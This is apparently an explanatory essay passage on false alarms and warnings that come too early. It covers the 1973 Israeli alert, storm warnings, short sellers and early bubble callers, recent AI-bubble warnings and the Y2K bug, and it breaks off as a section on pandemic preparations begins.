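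It may not extend to much worse alarms either. In *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness*, Diack, Blundell and Li (2024) had experts review 315 conflict alerts issued over 11 months by a system in West African airspace, and the experts classified 313 as false. A controller there could ignore every alert for months and almost never be wrong, which would be poor preparation for a true one.

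### Israel's alert of spring 1973

A false alarm in Israel in 1973 has become a standard example of the cry-wolf effect. In April, Israel received reports that Egypt would attack in May. One source was Ashraf Marwan, who was secretly passing information to Israel while working as an aide to the Egyptian president, Anwar Sadat. Eli Zeira, the head of Israeli military intelligence, thought war unlikely, but the chief of staff, David Elazar, put the army on an alert called Blue-White. The alert lasted until August, and no attack came. On 6 October Egypt and Syria attacked together, and Israel began its main call-up of reserves only that morning.

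The usual explanation is that the spring alert had cost too much to repeat. In his memoir *In Search of Identity* (1978), Sadat recounts that Israel's defence minister, Moshe Dayan, later complained that he had mobilized twice that year at $10 million a time and had not taken the third threat seriously. Some later accounts put the cost of the spring alert two or three times higher. Sadat is a poor witness here because the story presents the spring scare as a successful Egyptian trick. Others believe that Sadat did mean to attack in May and postponed. In that case, the warning that led to Blue-White was correct but early.

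Declassified documents show that analysts could also stop heeding such a warning without a costly alert. On 31 May 1973 the US State Department's intelligence bureau wrote that, without diplomatic progress, war by autumn would become a better than even bet. By early October American analysts again thought an attack unlikely, although the United States had not paid for a mobilization in the spring.

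There are other explanations for Israel's hesitation. The Agranat Commission, the official inquiry, blamed military intelligence's fixed belief that Egypt would not fight until it had aircraft able to strike deep inside Israel. Uri Bar-Joseph, in *The Watchman Fell Asleep* (2005), puts much of the blame on Zeira, who let his superiors believe that special listening devices in Egypt were switched on when they were not. Yigal Kipnis, in *1973: The Road to War* (2013), stresses diplomacy, including Israel's assurances to Washington that it would not strike first. Evidence from the final hours supports the diplomatic explanation. According to the minutes of a meeting on the morning of 6 October, Dayan argued against a full call-up partly because it would make Israel look like the aggressor.

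Zeira's mistake in October can't have been a reaction to the false alarm, because Zeira had given the same reassurance in April. But the alert may have influenced Elazar, who overruled Zeira in April and seemed to be wrong, then largely accepted Zeira's view in October until the last day. A false alarm can raise the standing of the person who said there was nothing to fear, even if that person was right for bad reasons. This explanation is plausible, but a single case can't show that Elazar would have acted differently without Blue-White.

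### Explaining a false alarm

People can sometimes see for themselves why a warning proved false. In 1996 officials ordered evacuations in North and South Carolina for two hurricanes, Bertha and Fran. Both came ashore in North Carolina and largely spared South Carolina. *Public Perceptions of Flash Flood False Alarms* (Barnes, 2006) describes a study by Dow and Cutter, which found that the two needless evacuations had not put South Carolina residents off evacuating again. They planned to weigh several sources of information the next time. Evacuees could follow the storms for days and learn where they had landed, so they had little reason to think that officials had invented the danger. Barnes also cites research on a false report of a dam failure in California, which frustrated residents but did not make them less willing to respond.

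Barnes surveyed 419 people living in or beside floodplains in Denver. Of these, 77 percent said they would still trust warnings after one or two false alarms, and 78 percent wanted more warnings even if that meant more false alarms. Only about one in six of those contacted replied, and Barnes cautions that people may not do what they say. An experiment by Ugarov and colleagues gives another reason to doubt the answers, since participants underestimated how much false alarms would cost them.

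Tornado warnings usually end without explanation. Trainor and colleagues point out that the Weather Service has no official way to tell the public that a warning was a false alarm, or why, so people supply their own reasons. When interviewers asked people what a false alarm was, 41 percent described a reasonable warning of something that then failed to happen, such as a funnel cloud that never touched down. Another 35 percent described a warning with no good cause, which the Weather Service records as the same kind of error, and a few said that forecasters had lied.

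*False Alarms and Near Misses* advises forecasters to give the public the reasons, and Bolton and Katok's experiment offers some support. There is less support from the field. In the telephone survey, people who thought false alarms were unjustified were no less likely to act than people who thought they were reasonable. An explanation may therefore improve opinions of the forecaster without getting more people into shelters. It also won't undo every harm. Nautilus reports that Collienne Becker of Carnation, the town with the faulty dam siren, now leaves town every Wednesday because the sound of the siren brings back the day of the first false alarm.

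The Weather Service could test the advice cheaply. After each false alarm in a random half of counties, it could send a short message to the phones that received the warning. The message might say that radar had shown rotation but the storm weakened before a tornado formed. Researchers could then compare how many people in each half of the counties took shelter at the next warning.

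## Investors who called bubbles too soon

An investor who thinks shares are overpriced can bet that they will fall, and daily share prices then show how much the bet has gained or lost. Bubbles, in which prices rise far above what future earnings could justify, have therefore left unusually exact records of how much investors lost when they correctly predicted a fall but bet on it too early.

### How a correct bet loses money

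The usual way to bet against a share is to *sell it short*. An investor borrows the share, sells it, and hopes to buy it back more cheaply before returning it. Until then, the investor pays a fee for the loan and leaves a deposit, called *margin*, with the broker as security. If the price rises, the broker asks for more margin. An investor who can't pay has to buy the share back at the higher price.

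Suppose a fund with $100 million of clients' money borrows and sells 500,000 shares at $100 each, because the manager thinks each is worth $50. The price rises by 30 percent a year for two years, then falls to $50 in the third. Borrowing the shares costs 2 percent of their value each year, and the broker requires the fund's capital to be at least half their value.

| | Start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
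|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share price | $100 | $130 | $169 | $50 |
| Value of the borrowed shares | $50m | $65m | $84.5m | $25m |
| Fund's capital if clients stay | $100m | $84m | $63m | $121m |
| Fund's capital if clients leave | $100m | $64m | $0 | $0 |

The fund lost $16 million in the first year, and clients withdrew $20 million. After the second year they asked for the rest, so the manager had to pay $169 each for shares that would cost $50 a year later. The fund lost about $37 million, although its forecast was correct and it would have made $21 million if its clients had been patient.

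A short position also grows as it loses money. The borrowed shares were worth half the fund's capital at the start. Even if every client had stayed, the shares would have been worth a third more than the fund's capital after two years. If the price had then risen another 17 percent before it fell, the broker would have demanded money that the fund didn't have, even with every client still invested.

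### Clients who judge by results

A trader can run out of money even when the eventual profit is certain. In *The Limits of Arbitrage*, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) imagine two identical contracts for German government bonds, one trading at 240,000 marks in London and the other at 245,000 in Frankfurt. A trader who buys the London contract and sells the Frankfurt one must eventually gain 5,000 marks, because the two prices have to meet. The exchanges require deposits totaling 6,500 marks. If the Frankfurt price first rises to 250,000, the trader must deposit another 5,000 marks or close the position at a loss.

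Most professional traders use other people's money, which makes the problem worse. Their clients can't understand the strategy, so they judge it by past returns. If clients can't tell whether a loss came from bad luck or poor management, it is reasonable for them to leave, but they may withdraw their money just when the bet has become most attractive.

Shleifer and Vishny give a numerical example in which an asset is underpriced rather than overpriced. It is certain to be worth 1.00 in the end, but pessimistic traders have pushed its price down to 0.90, even though specialist funds have invested all their capital of 0.20 in it. For every dollar the funds lose, clients withdraw another 20 cents. If the pessimism deepens, the price falls to 0.76 and the funds' capital to 0.16. Holding the asset to the end would then return 31 percent, up from 11 percent, but the funds have to sell about 4 percent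 of their holdings, which adds to the fall in price.

New managers are the most exposed to withdrawals, because they have no record to reassure clients. A manager can forbid withdrawals for a year or more, but clients then want something in return for the risk of being stuck with a bad manager. Using a model fitted to hedge fund data, *Hedge funds signaling and optimal lockup* finds that such restrictions reduce the problem but do not remove it, and that the average manager of a new fund still gives up about 1.5 percentage points of return a year to build a reputation.

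### Why informed traders wait for one another

In Shleifer and Vishny's model, the investors who know the price is wrong don't have enough money to correct it. Abreu and Brunnermeier's *Bubbles and Crashes* (2003) assumes that these investors do have enough money between them, but the bubble still grows.

In this model, a price rises for good reasons until some unknown date, and after that it rises only because of enthusiasm. Informed traders notice the change one after another, and none of them knows whether they are among the first or the last to notice. The bubble bursts once a certain share of them have sold, or when it reaches a maximum size. A trader who sells too soon misses the gains still to come, and one who sells too late loses them all. The best moment to sell is when

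h = (g − r)/β,

where h is the chance of a crash per unit of time, g is the growth rate of the price, r is the interest rate on safe savings, and β is the fraction of the price that a crash would wipe out. If the price is growing by 30 percent a year, savings earn 5 percent and a crash would halve the price, then h is 0.25/0.5, or 0.5 a year. That is about 4 percent a month. A trader who is sure that the shares are worth half their price, but sees only a 2 percent chance of a crash this month, should keep them.

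Because everyone reasons this way, knowledge of the bubble can spread widely without ending it. Suppose that traders notice the bubble at a steady rate over 24 months, that each waits six months after noticing before selling, and that the bubble bursts once a quarter of them have sold. The crash then comes after 12 months, when half of them know. If traders notice at sufficiently different times, selling by those who know never bursts the bubble. A public event can end it sooner by giving everyone the same moment to sell, even if the event contains little news.

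This behaviour is rational for each trader, but it makes silence among experts poor evidence that they see no danger, because they may be waiting for one another.

### What hedge funds did before 2000

Brunnermeier and Nagel (2004), in *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble*, used quarterly filings to examine the shareholdings of 53 hedge fund managers from 1998 to 2000. When the technology-heavy Nasdaq index peaked in March 2000, the managers had 31 percent of their shareholdings in the most highly priced technology companies, which made up 21 percent of the market. Because the filings didn't include short positions, Brunnermeier and Nagel also checked the funds' returns and found no sign that hidden bets against technology offset these holdings.

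The managers seem to have timed their trades skillfully. They tended to sell each technology share before its price collapsed, and their technology holdings beat comparable shares by about 4.5 percent a quarter. With only 12 quarters of data, some of that could be luck. *Who Drove and Burst the Tech Bubble?* (2011) describes a similar pattern among institutions generally, which bought technology shares until March 2000 and then sold together while individual investors increased their pace of buying.

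Stanley Druckenmiller, who managed money for George Soros, got the timing wrong in both directions. In spring 1999 he was betting that the internet bubble would burst. It didn't, and in the third quarter Soros's firm raised its technology holdings from under 20 percent of its stock portfolio to about 60 percent. The most expensive technology shares then almost doubled in five months, and the firm gained new clients. Druckenmiller was still heavily invested when prices fell, and he resigned in April 2000. "We thought it was the eighth inning, and it was the ninth," he said, as quoted by Abreu and Brunnermeier.

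### How often a sharp rise ends in a crash

Famous bubbles are a misleading sample because people remember the ones that burst. Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2018), in *Bubbles for Fama*, avoided this problem by applying a fixed rule to American industries from 1928 to 2012. They flagged an industry whenever its shares had returned at least 100 percent in two years and had beaten the market by 100 percentage points. Of the 40 cases they flagged, 21 ended in a crash, meaning a fall of at least 40 percent within the next two years.

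False alarms made up 48 percent of the rule's warnings. A stricter rule is more accurate, since the chance of a crash was 20 percent after a rise of 50 percent relative to the market, but 80 percent after a rise of 150 percent. Investors who wait for the larger rise therefore get far fewer false alarms, but some bubbles will burst before reaching it.

Even the correct warnings came early. In the 21 cases that ended in a crash, prices rose another 30 percent on average and peaked about six months after the flag. The rule flagged computer hardware in March 1999, and its shares gained another 113 percent over the next 17 months. Two years after the flag, they were 32 percent below their March 1999 level. After one year, seven of the 21 industries still showed a gain, so a third of the correct warnings would have looked wrong at that point. After two years, investors had lost money in 20 of the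 21 industries.

Betting against all 40 industries would have earned nothing, because their average return over the next two years was zero. The 19 that didn't crash gained 46 percent on average, which offset the losses in the others. This partly supports the economist Eugene Fama, who doubts that anyone can identify bubbles in advance. But Greenwood and colleagues also found signs that helped distinguish the industries that crashed from those that didn't, including a jump in volatility, a rush of new share issues and faster gains among young companies than old ones. They had few independent cases, since several of the 40 industries belonged to the same boom. They found similar results in foreign markets, where 53 of 107 sharp rises were followed by crashes.

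### Four warners and what they staked

The table compares four people who saw trouble before the crashes of 2000 and 2008. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, is only a rough guide to the last two cases, which concerned banks and mortgages.

| Warner | Date | S&P 500 then | Next peak | Next low | Staked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alan Greenspan | December 1996 | 744 | 1,527 (March 2000) | 777 (October 2002) | Reputation |
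| Julian Robertson | 1999 | 1,229 in January | 1,527 (March 2000) | 777 (October 2002) | Clients' money and the firm |
| Michael Burry | May 2005 | 1,191 | 1,565 (October 2007) | 677 (March 2009) | Clients' money and the firm |
| Raghuram Rajan | August 2005 | 1,205 | 1,565 (October 2007) | 677 (March 2009) | Reputation |

Greenspan, then chairman of the US Federal Reserve, asked in a speech on 5 December 1996 how anyone could know when "irrational exuberance" had pushed prices too high. American shares fell by less than 1 percent the next day and soon resumed their climb. In Abreu and Brunnermeier's model, a public event like this speech can lead traders to sell together, but that didn't happen here. The S&P 500 doubled over the next three years or so, and even at its low in 2002 it stood 4 percent above its level on the day of the speech, so someone who had sold a broad range of shares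 that evening could not have bought them back for less during the crash. The Nasdaq, however, fell to about 14 percent below its 1996 level.

The speech was a false alarm by the two-year standard of Greenwood and colleagues, but it did Greenspan little harm. The Federal Reserve raised interest rates only once in the next two and a half years, by a quarter of a point, and his reputation rose with the market. After 2008, critics blamed him for low interest rates and weak regulation before the housing crash, and missing that crash hurt him more than his early warning about shares had. Robert Shiller, an economist who had also called shares too expensive in December 1996, shared a Nobel prize with Fama in 2013.

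Being early did far more harm to Robertson's firm, Tiger Management. It sold almost all its technology shares in 1999, and one of its funds was betting against the sector. In October Tiger extended the notice period for withdrawals from three months to six, but that fund still lost about a quarter of its assets to withdrawals in the last three months of the year. Robertson announced its liquidation in March 2000, just as technology shares began to fall. Brunnermeier and Nagel treat the case as a vivid example of what Shleifer and Vishny had predicted, though Tiger's heavy losses on the Japanese yen in 1998 also contributed. Robertson's reputation recovered quickly, and he went on to finance a generation of younger managers.

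In August 2005 Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, spoke to central bankers at Jackson Hole, Wyoming. His paper, *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?*, argued that pay in finance rewarded people for taking hidden risks of rare but very large losses, and that in a crisis banks might stop lending to one another. Lawrence Summers, a former US treasury secretary, called its basic premise "largely misguided". Two years later, banks largely stopped lending to one another. Rajan had named no date or price, so a 30 percent rise in shares didn't refute him, but others could still check the mechanism he described. He later became governor of India's central bank.

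In May 2005, Burry, who ran a small fund called Scion Capital, began buying credit default swaps on bonds backed by risky mortgages. The buyer of a swap pays a premium each year, as with insurance, and collects if the bonds fail. Unlike a short seller, whose losses have no limit, the buyer can't lose more than the premiums. At $2 a year for $100 of cover, a buyer who was ten years early would have paid $20 and would still collect $100 if the bonds became worthless.

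Burry's clients were less patient. Michael Lewis recounts in *The Big Short* (2010) that Scion lost 18 percent in 2006 while the stock market rose, and that Burry stopped clients from withdrawing the money tied up in the swaps. Some threatened to sue. The restriction kept the bet in place until it paid off in 2007, and clients who had stayed from the fund's start in 2000 until June 2008 gained 489 percent after fees. Burry became famous for his foresight, but his clients remembered the losses and locked accounts. Many left, and he closed the fund in 2008.

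These four investors are known because a crash came, and it is harder to find people who staked their careers on a crash in one of the 19 industries that kept rising.

### Warnings about an AI bubble

People have been warning since 2025 that investors are paying too much for AI companies. In August of that year OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that investors as a whole were overexcited about AI. On 8 October the Bank of England warned of a growing risk of a sharp fall in share prices and compared some valuations with those of 2000. In November Burry disclosed bets against the chip maker Nvidia and the software company Palantir, closed his new fund to outside investors, and then started a newsletter.

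The Bank of England has warned about AI several times. In its half-yearly review in July 2026, it added AI to its list of financial risks (The News International, *Bank of England warns AI poses growing threat to financial stability*, 2026). On 1 October its governor, Andrew Bailey, spoke of possible market shocks, and the Bank pointed to about $450 billion of AI-related debt issued that year (Dina, *Not everybody always wins*, 2026). *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports a further warning on 9 November that profits from AI might arrive late.

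Prices have fallen since the autumn, but so far the drop is not on the scale of the 2000 crash. The Chinese financial site CFi.CN, in *AI交易信心重燃助美股结束惨淡月* (2026), dates the peak to early October 2026 and describes investors as split over whether the bubble is deflating slowly or about to burst. AI shares regained some ground after what Choe (2026), in *Nvidia and other AI stocks rise and help Wall Street recover more*, calls a "brutal sell-off". The Nasdaq closed at 24,800 on 1 December, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026). Three days later it was down to 24,187.

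The latest fall had several causes. The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026) cites weak employment figures and a report that Nvidia would be late with its quarterly accounts. The news about OpenAI's sales was the most relevant to whether this is a bubble. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) reports that sales were running at about $50 billion a year, no higher than two months earlier and nearly 20 percent below the company's target. Bailey had warned of slow revenue, though one disappointing quarter doesn't show that the investment as a whole will fail to pay.

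On 4 December 2026 the S&P 500, at 7,297, was 8 percent higher than on the day of the Bank's October 2025 warning, and the Nasdaq was 5 percent higher. Savings at 4 percent interest would have earned almost 5 percent over those 14 months, so an investor who sold a Nasdaq fund on the day of the warning and saved the money has lost almost nothing by being early, leaving aside dividends. A short seller would have had to keep paying margin until the autumn peak.

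By Greenwood and colleagues' two-year standard, nobody can judge the 2025 warning until October 2027. The warning of 1 October 2026 may have come almost exactly at the top, but that would be weak evidence of skill at timing, because an institution that warns every few months will eventually warn just before a fall.

### What a public warner can lose

A scientist or official who warns of a danger pays no margin or borrowing fee, and nobody can force them to withdraw the warning if the harm comes late. In that respect Rajan was much safer than Robertson, although both were right.

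An audience can leave a public warner just as clients can leave an investor, because people who can't judge the argument judge the warner by results. The warner may therefore lose the most attention when the danger is closest. Burry could stop his clients from withdrawing their money for a while, but a public warner can't make an audience stay. The nearest equivalent is to state at the start how long the danger might take to arrive, so that a quiet first year doesn't count as a failure.

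People who hear a public warning have less evidence to judge it by than investors do. Market prices change daily, so Burry's clients could at least see the mortgage bonds weaken in 2007, but most dangers outside markets have no comparable daily measure. Burry could also profit while everyone else ignored him, whereas a public warning does good only if other people act on it.

An early warning can be an advantage for regulators because it gives them time to act. They could have used the two years after Rajan's speech to make banks hold more capital against losses. A trader betting on a crash gains nothing from the years before it and has to pay to keep the bet open.

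## The Y2K computer bug

Many computer programs in the 1990s stored the year as two digits, so they would treat 1 January 2000 as 1 January 1900. People called this fault the Y2K ("year 2000") bug. Unlike investors who bet on a crash, programmers knew exactly when it would cause trouble.

Bowen (2015) illustrates the fault using a program that calculates a person's age by subtracting the last two digits of the birth year from those of the current year. For someone born in 1970, the calculation in 1995 was 95 − 70 = 25. In 2000 it became 00 − 70 = −70. The program might then stop with an error or carry on with the wrong age, which could be worse because people might not notice.

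### From technical notes to public alarm

Programmers adopted two-digit years in the 1950s and 1960s, when computer memory was very expensive, and expected their programs to be obsolete long before 2000. Bob Bemer, an American computer scientist, warned against the practice in print in 1971 and 1979, with little effect. In Columbia Engineering's *Y2K Oral History*, the former IBM manager Capers Jones recalls that the company knew about the problem "pretty early". He paid it little attention until the 1990s, because software had other faults involving dates.

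Early failures made the danger easier to see. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) describes a British shop that reportedly rejected tinned meat in the late 1980s because its computer read an expiry date in 2000 as 1900. In 1992, an infant class in the United States invited Mary Bandar, aged 104, to join because her birth year was recorded as "88". The consultant Peter de Jager spread the warning through the industry with his 1993 article "Doomsday 2000". But a British survey in 1995 found that only 15 percent of senior managers were fully aware of the problem, compared with 70 percent of computing managers.

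Politicians took up the problem even later. President Clinton created a council to coordinate the American response in February 1998, less than two years before the deadline. That June, Senator Robert Bennett, who chaired a special Senate committee on Y2K, said he didn't know whether to expect "a bump in the road" or a world recession, according to FindLaw's *Year 2000 Report* (1999). The research firm Forrester predicted serious failures at 300 of the world's largest corporations, according to Archives of IT. In February 1999, the committee's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* criticized a lack of leadership and said that emergency planning had barely begun. Some people stored bottled water and canned food.

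### What people spent

The usual estimate of American spending on Y2K is about $100 billion, or $365 a person. Brown and Campbell (1999), in *The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States*, based this estimate on two calculations. Analysts at the Federal Reserve estimated business spending from company filings, added government spending, and reached $65 billion for 1998 to 2000. The research firm IDC surveyed about 2,200 organisations and reached $114 billion for 1995 to 2001. IDC's figure for 1998 to 2000 alone is $66 billion, so the two estimates agree well. But firms found it hard to separate Y2K repairs from ordinary maintenance, and Brown and Campbell were confident only that the total would be at least $50 billion and probably no more than $150 billion.

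The worldwide cost estimate of $300 billion to $500 billion is much less certain. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) attributes the upper figure to a journalist at *Newsweek*, while IDC estimated $320 billion. Many organisations estimated their costs at a dollar per line of code. The World Bank-funded International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000) reports that repairs cost $1 to $2 a line in 1996 but that automated tools later cut this to a few cents. Anyone who kept using the dollar rule would have overestimated the cost.

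### Was the money wasted?

The date change on 1 January 2000 caused hundreds of small faults but no disaster. In *The Y2K scare*, Quiggin (2005) argues that most of the money spent preparing for it was wasted. An Australian economist, he had said in 1999 that the danger was overstated. He points out that countries, small firms and schools that did little had few problems, and concludes that most organisations should have waited for faults to appear and then repaired them, a policy called *fix on failure*. He makes an exception for a few critical systems that have to run continuously.

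Thomas, a software engineer who led the Y2K work at the consulting firm Deloitte, answers that engineers found and corrected thousands of faults in time. He argues that latecomers did well because they could use software patches and tools that others had already paid for. Both men had a stake in the argument, since Thomas had sold the repairs and Quiggin had publicly doubted them.

Repair records show that the fault was real. In a test, the operators of a Swedish nuclear reactor set its computers to 1 January 2000, and the computers shut the reactor down. When Chrysler ran the same test at a car plant, the security system let nobody in or out. Britain's Ministry of Defence, which had about 1,700 critical systems at risk, reported that 35 percent needed fixing. For some systems, the price of repairs was also clearly reasonable. According to the UK Government's *Modernising Government in Action*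 (2000), the tax office spent £30 million on repairs, and a failure could have cost ten times as much. Under the cost-loss rule, those repairs were worth making if the chance of such a failure was above 10 percent.

Elsewhere, engineers checked many devices and found very few faults. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers, of which 83 used dates and only about three had a Y2K problem. Tests like these don't show how much harm a fault would have done before somebody repaired it, so comparing prepared and unprepared places matters more to the dispute.

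Italy is Quiggin's best example. Its official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and Italians concentrated on critical systems. A British campaign group, Taskforce 2000, advised travellers to stay away for five weeks around the new year. Nothing serious went wrong, although courthouse computers got prisoners' dates wrong by a century. But Italians did prepare. Thomas cites an estimate that they spent $97 per telephone line in 1999, compared with $195 in the United States. Guenier (2000), who ran Taskforce 2000, writes in *Y2K aftermath* that large Italian companies treated Y2K as a global problem and worked on it whatever their government did. This is hard to reconcile with the group's travel warning.

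Italy shows that a rich country could start late and spend half as much without visible harm. Cheaper tools probably explain part of the saving. If so, Quiggin replies, Australia should have waited for them too. That is a fair point about Australia, but someone had to pay to develop the tools, and the countries most dependent on computers had the most to lose by waiting.

Russia is a weaker example. In October 1999 American intelligence analysts thought it faced uniquely widespread and lasting failures. The Kremlin press office lost the ability to send email, but Russian gas kept flowing, as the Finnish company that depended on it had predicted. Russians relied less on computers and were used to coping when equipment broke down, so their experience is weak evidence of the risk to a bank in New York.

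The Conversation mentions South Korea as another country that supposedly did little to prepare and avoided serious harm, but gives no figure for its spending. About 900 South Korean families lost their heating, and a court summoned 170 people to trial in January 1900. Neither side can conclude much from South Korea's case without knowing what had been repaired there.

Small firms provide a better test because some installed an upgrade that others using the same software did not. American merchants who had not installed a free upgrade to their card-payment program charged customers more than once for the same purchase. As Thomas argues, the upgrade prevented a real failure, but as Quiggin argues, merchants without it could install it afterwards. Most of the 23 million small businesses in the United States reported no trouble. In surveys before the new year, more than 70 percent of companies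 said they had already experienced Y2K faults, almost all of which the public had not noticed. Preparing could also be risky for a struggling firm. Lamonts, a chain of 38 department stores, filed for bankruptcy and partly blamed unexpected Y2K costs.

Schools were among the least prepared organisations in America, but Quiggin reports that they too reopened with few problems. A school can usually manage for a day with the wrong date on its computers, so this supports a fix-on-failure approach for schools but not for hospitals.

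The worst British failure was in a program that nine hospitals used to estimate pregnant women's risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. From January 2000 it used the wrong ages for the women. More than 150 received wrong results, and staff told some at high risk that they needed no further tests. Nobody found the error until a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusual number of babies with the condition. Fixing systems only after they fail depends on somebody noticing the failure, and a wrong risk estimate is much harder to notice than a dead payment terminal.

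Outcomes abroad may also have been worse than they looked. The Senate committee found that reliable news services had reported many incidents in 32 countries that officially reported none. Bennett said that people overseas were embarrassed to talk about their problems, according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*. That embarrassment could hide many small faults, though a national blackout would still have been noticed.

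The evidence supports repairing critical systems, and those whose errors would be hard to see, before the deadline. It also suggests that people wasted a good deal of money on the rest, though nobody knows how much. Leon Kappelman, an information systems professor who worked on Y2K committees, told Slate that 80 to 90 percent of the money was well spent, but that was a guess. Quiggin's "most" is no better measured. He notes that Australia's official account of the A$12 billion effort ran to 17 pages and did not compare costs with benefits.

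### When to stop

Although everyone knew the date, people ignored the Y2K problem when it was cheap to solve. If programmers had used four-digit years in new software from the early 1980s, when memory was already much cheaper, there would have been far less to repair. Quiggin observes that by the time politicians became interested, it was too late for a low-cost solution.

Organisations kept checking low-risk equipment after the evidence had become reassuring. Quiggin argues that by early 1999 there was enough evidence to switch to "fix on failure", which meant repairing systems only when they failed. IDC's estimates of American spending, the latest of which are forecasts, show how much a switch could still have saved.

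| Year | Spending | Share of the total spent by year's end |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | $4.6 billion | 4% |
| 1996 | $15.5 billion | 18% |
| 1997 | $27.3 billion | 42% |
| 1998 | $31.9 billion | 70% |
| 1999 | $28.9 billion | 95% |
| 2000–2001 | $5.8 billion | 100% |

Stopping all work at the start of 1999 would have saved about $35 billion. Stopping in the middle of the year would have saved about $20 billion, assuming even spending through the year. The true saving would have been smaller, because critical systems still needed testing. Even if Quiggin is right that most of the $114 billion was wasted, most of the waste happened before his evidence was available.

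Anyone reviewing the problem in mid-1999 would have had several reasons for confidence. Many organisations had started their 2000 financial year, so their accounting programs were already handling dates in 2000. The consulting firm Gartner had estimated that 35 percent of failures would occur during 1999, but nobody had reported one in a critical system. In a July poll of American manufacturers, 80 percent said they had finished their Y2K work, and 97 percent expected little or no effect.

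The quiet months didn't justify Quiggin's inference that the best estimate of critical failures in 2000 was zero, even without further repairs. Brown and Campbell explain that programs that look ahead to future dates mostly do forecasting and scheduling, which an organisation can manage without for a while. Many large organisations had also made their repairs by then, so their success didn't show what would happen to unrepaired systems. In December 1999, a fault in card terminals that looked four working days ahead disrupted sales across Britain, and retailers claimed to have lost $5 million.

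The review could have helped most by examining chips built into equipment such as lifts and pumps. Early in 1999, experts expected 2 to 3 percent of them to fail. By the last quarter, tests had reduced the estimate to 0.001 percent. If checking a chip costs $100, finding one faulty chip costs $5,000 at a failure rate of 2 percent, which a factory might gladly pay, but $10 million at 0.001 percent.

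Companies had been testing chips for years, and Ford had concluded that its cars had no hidden Y2K faults. A review that pooled companies' results might have made the lower figure public months sooner. Lawyers were an obstacle to sharing results. In one survey, 22 percent of firms said they were better prepared than their lawyers allowed them to say.

Officials could then have told organisations to finish testing critical systems and any others whose errors would be hard to notice, but to stop checking fax machines and microwave ovens. They could have withdrawn the warnings against visiting Italy. They could also have left a random sample of low-risk systems unrepaired, which would have shown what the repairs achieved and might have settled the later argument.

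Few managers had any reason to ask for such a review. Quiggin points out that anyone who stopped early would be blamed, and perhaps sued, if a system then failed, while anyone who overspent could say the spending had worked. Guenier knew of no major organisation that had scaled down its project as it learned more. He offers this as evidence that the work was necessary, but managers who feared blame would also have avoided scaling down.

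### How people remember it

Y2K soon became a standard example of experts being wrong. Thomas complains that people use it to argue for ignoring warnings about climate change. The Conversation adds that anti-vaccination activists use it too, and some AI sceptics have done the same.

Neither source measures lost trust. People who already reject climate science may simply find Y2K a convenient example. Researchers could look for a cry-wolf effect by comparing old surveys of trust in experts across countries with different levels of alarm about Y2K. Italy would be a useful case because the head of its Y2K body estimated in 1999 that only 15 percent of Italians knew what the bug was.

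The experts' last forecasts were good. Gartner had raised the alarm for years, but in August 1999 it expected the date to pass "somewhat unnoticed" by the public. In November, Brown and Campbell predicted at most a brief effect on American growth. Because the experts publicly changed their minds before the deadline, anyone who remembers only the forecasts of 1998 will wrongly think they failed.

Y2K is also a poor guide to climate warnings. Quiggin's *Y2K*, written 25 years after the event, contrasts the decades of research behind climate warnings with the almost complete lack of peer-reviewed work on how serious the computer problem was. He adds that the sceptics who predicted a quiet new year got no credit either.

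The repairs did bring other benefits. Many organisations made their first full list of their computer systems, and one region of the British customs service then cut its local administrative systems by almost 60 percent. Some experts told Slate that Y2K preparations helped keep New York's communications working on 11 September 2001. The Inter-American Development Bank's *Lessons of Y2K* (1999) credits the work with modernising equipment at organisations that planned ahead. The bank itself spent $17 million, or about $7,000 per employee.

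New equipment has some value even if the old equipment would have survived, so the money can't be classed simply as well spent or wasted. But buying under a deadline is risky. Thomas describes an Australian utility that rushed in a replacement system, could no longer send accurate bills, and ran out of money before the state government rescued it.

Readiness declined quickly. The Senate committee disbanded on 29 February 2000 and the International Y2K Cooperation Center planned to close the next day, although both thought that similar networks could help with later computer threats. The official commission on the attacks of 11 September, quoted in Slate, found that American agencies had worked together unusually well in the last weeks of 1999, but that "after the millennium alert, the government relaxed."

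### The next date

Some Y2K repairs only postponed the fault. Programmers short of time often kept two-digit years and had the program treat a range such as 00 to 50 as 2000 to 2050. A program with that range will mistake 2051 for 1951 if it is still in use then.

A larger problem arrives in 2038. Many older systems count the seconds since the start of 1970 and can't count past 2,147,483,647. They will reach that number on 19 January 2038, and a second later their clocks will jump back to December 1901. Storing the count in 64 bits instead of 32 prevents this for about 292 billion years.

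Engineers are making this change as part of routine maintenance, without a public campaign like the one in 1998. Most current computers and phones already use the longer count. Linux, the operating system that runs much of the internet, has supported it on older 32-bit machines since 2020. Debian, a widely used version of Linux, adopted it for nearly all its remaining 32-bit editions in August 2025, but left out the edition for old Intel PCs so that existing programs would still run. The harder cases are industrial equipment that owners seldom update, and old databases and file formats that store the shorter count.

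In 2000 the Senate committee predicted that 2038 would not cause widespread trouble, partly because Y2K had made programmers alert to such dates. That prediction still looks reasonable for mainstream software. In December 2026, just over 11 years remain, about as long as remained before Y2K in late 1988, when few organisations had started repairs.

Programs that calculate dates 12 years ahead, for a loan or a pension, can already run into the limit. If companies published those failures, engineers could estimate how common the fault is and decide which equipment to check, without waiting until the last quarter of 2037.

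## Pandemic preparations made before they were needed

Unlike the programmers who prepared for Y2K, health officials have to guess when the next pandemic will come and which virus will cause it. They can be wrong about one strain and still be right about the broader danger. Between 1976 and 2009, governments prepared three times for a deadly flu pandemic that either did not come or turned out mild. In 2020, a coronavirus caused a far worse pandemic, which showed how much of that earlier preparation remained.

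### The American vaccinations of 1976

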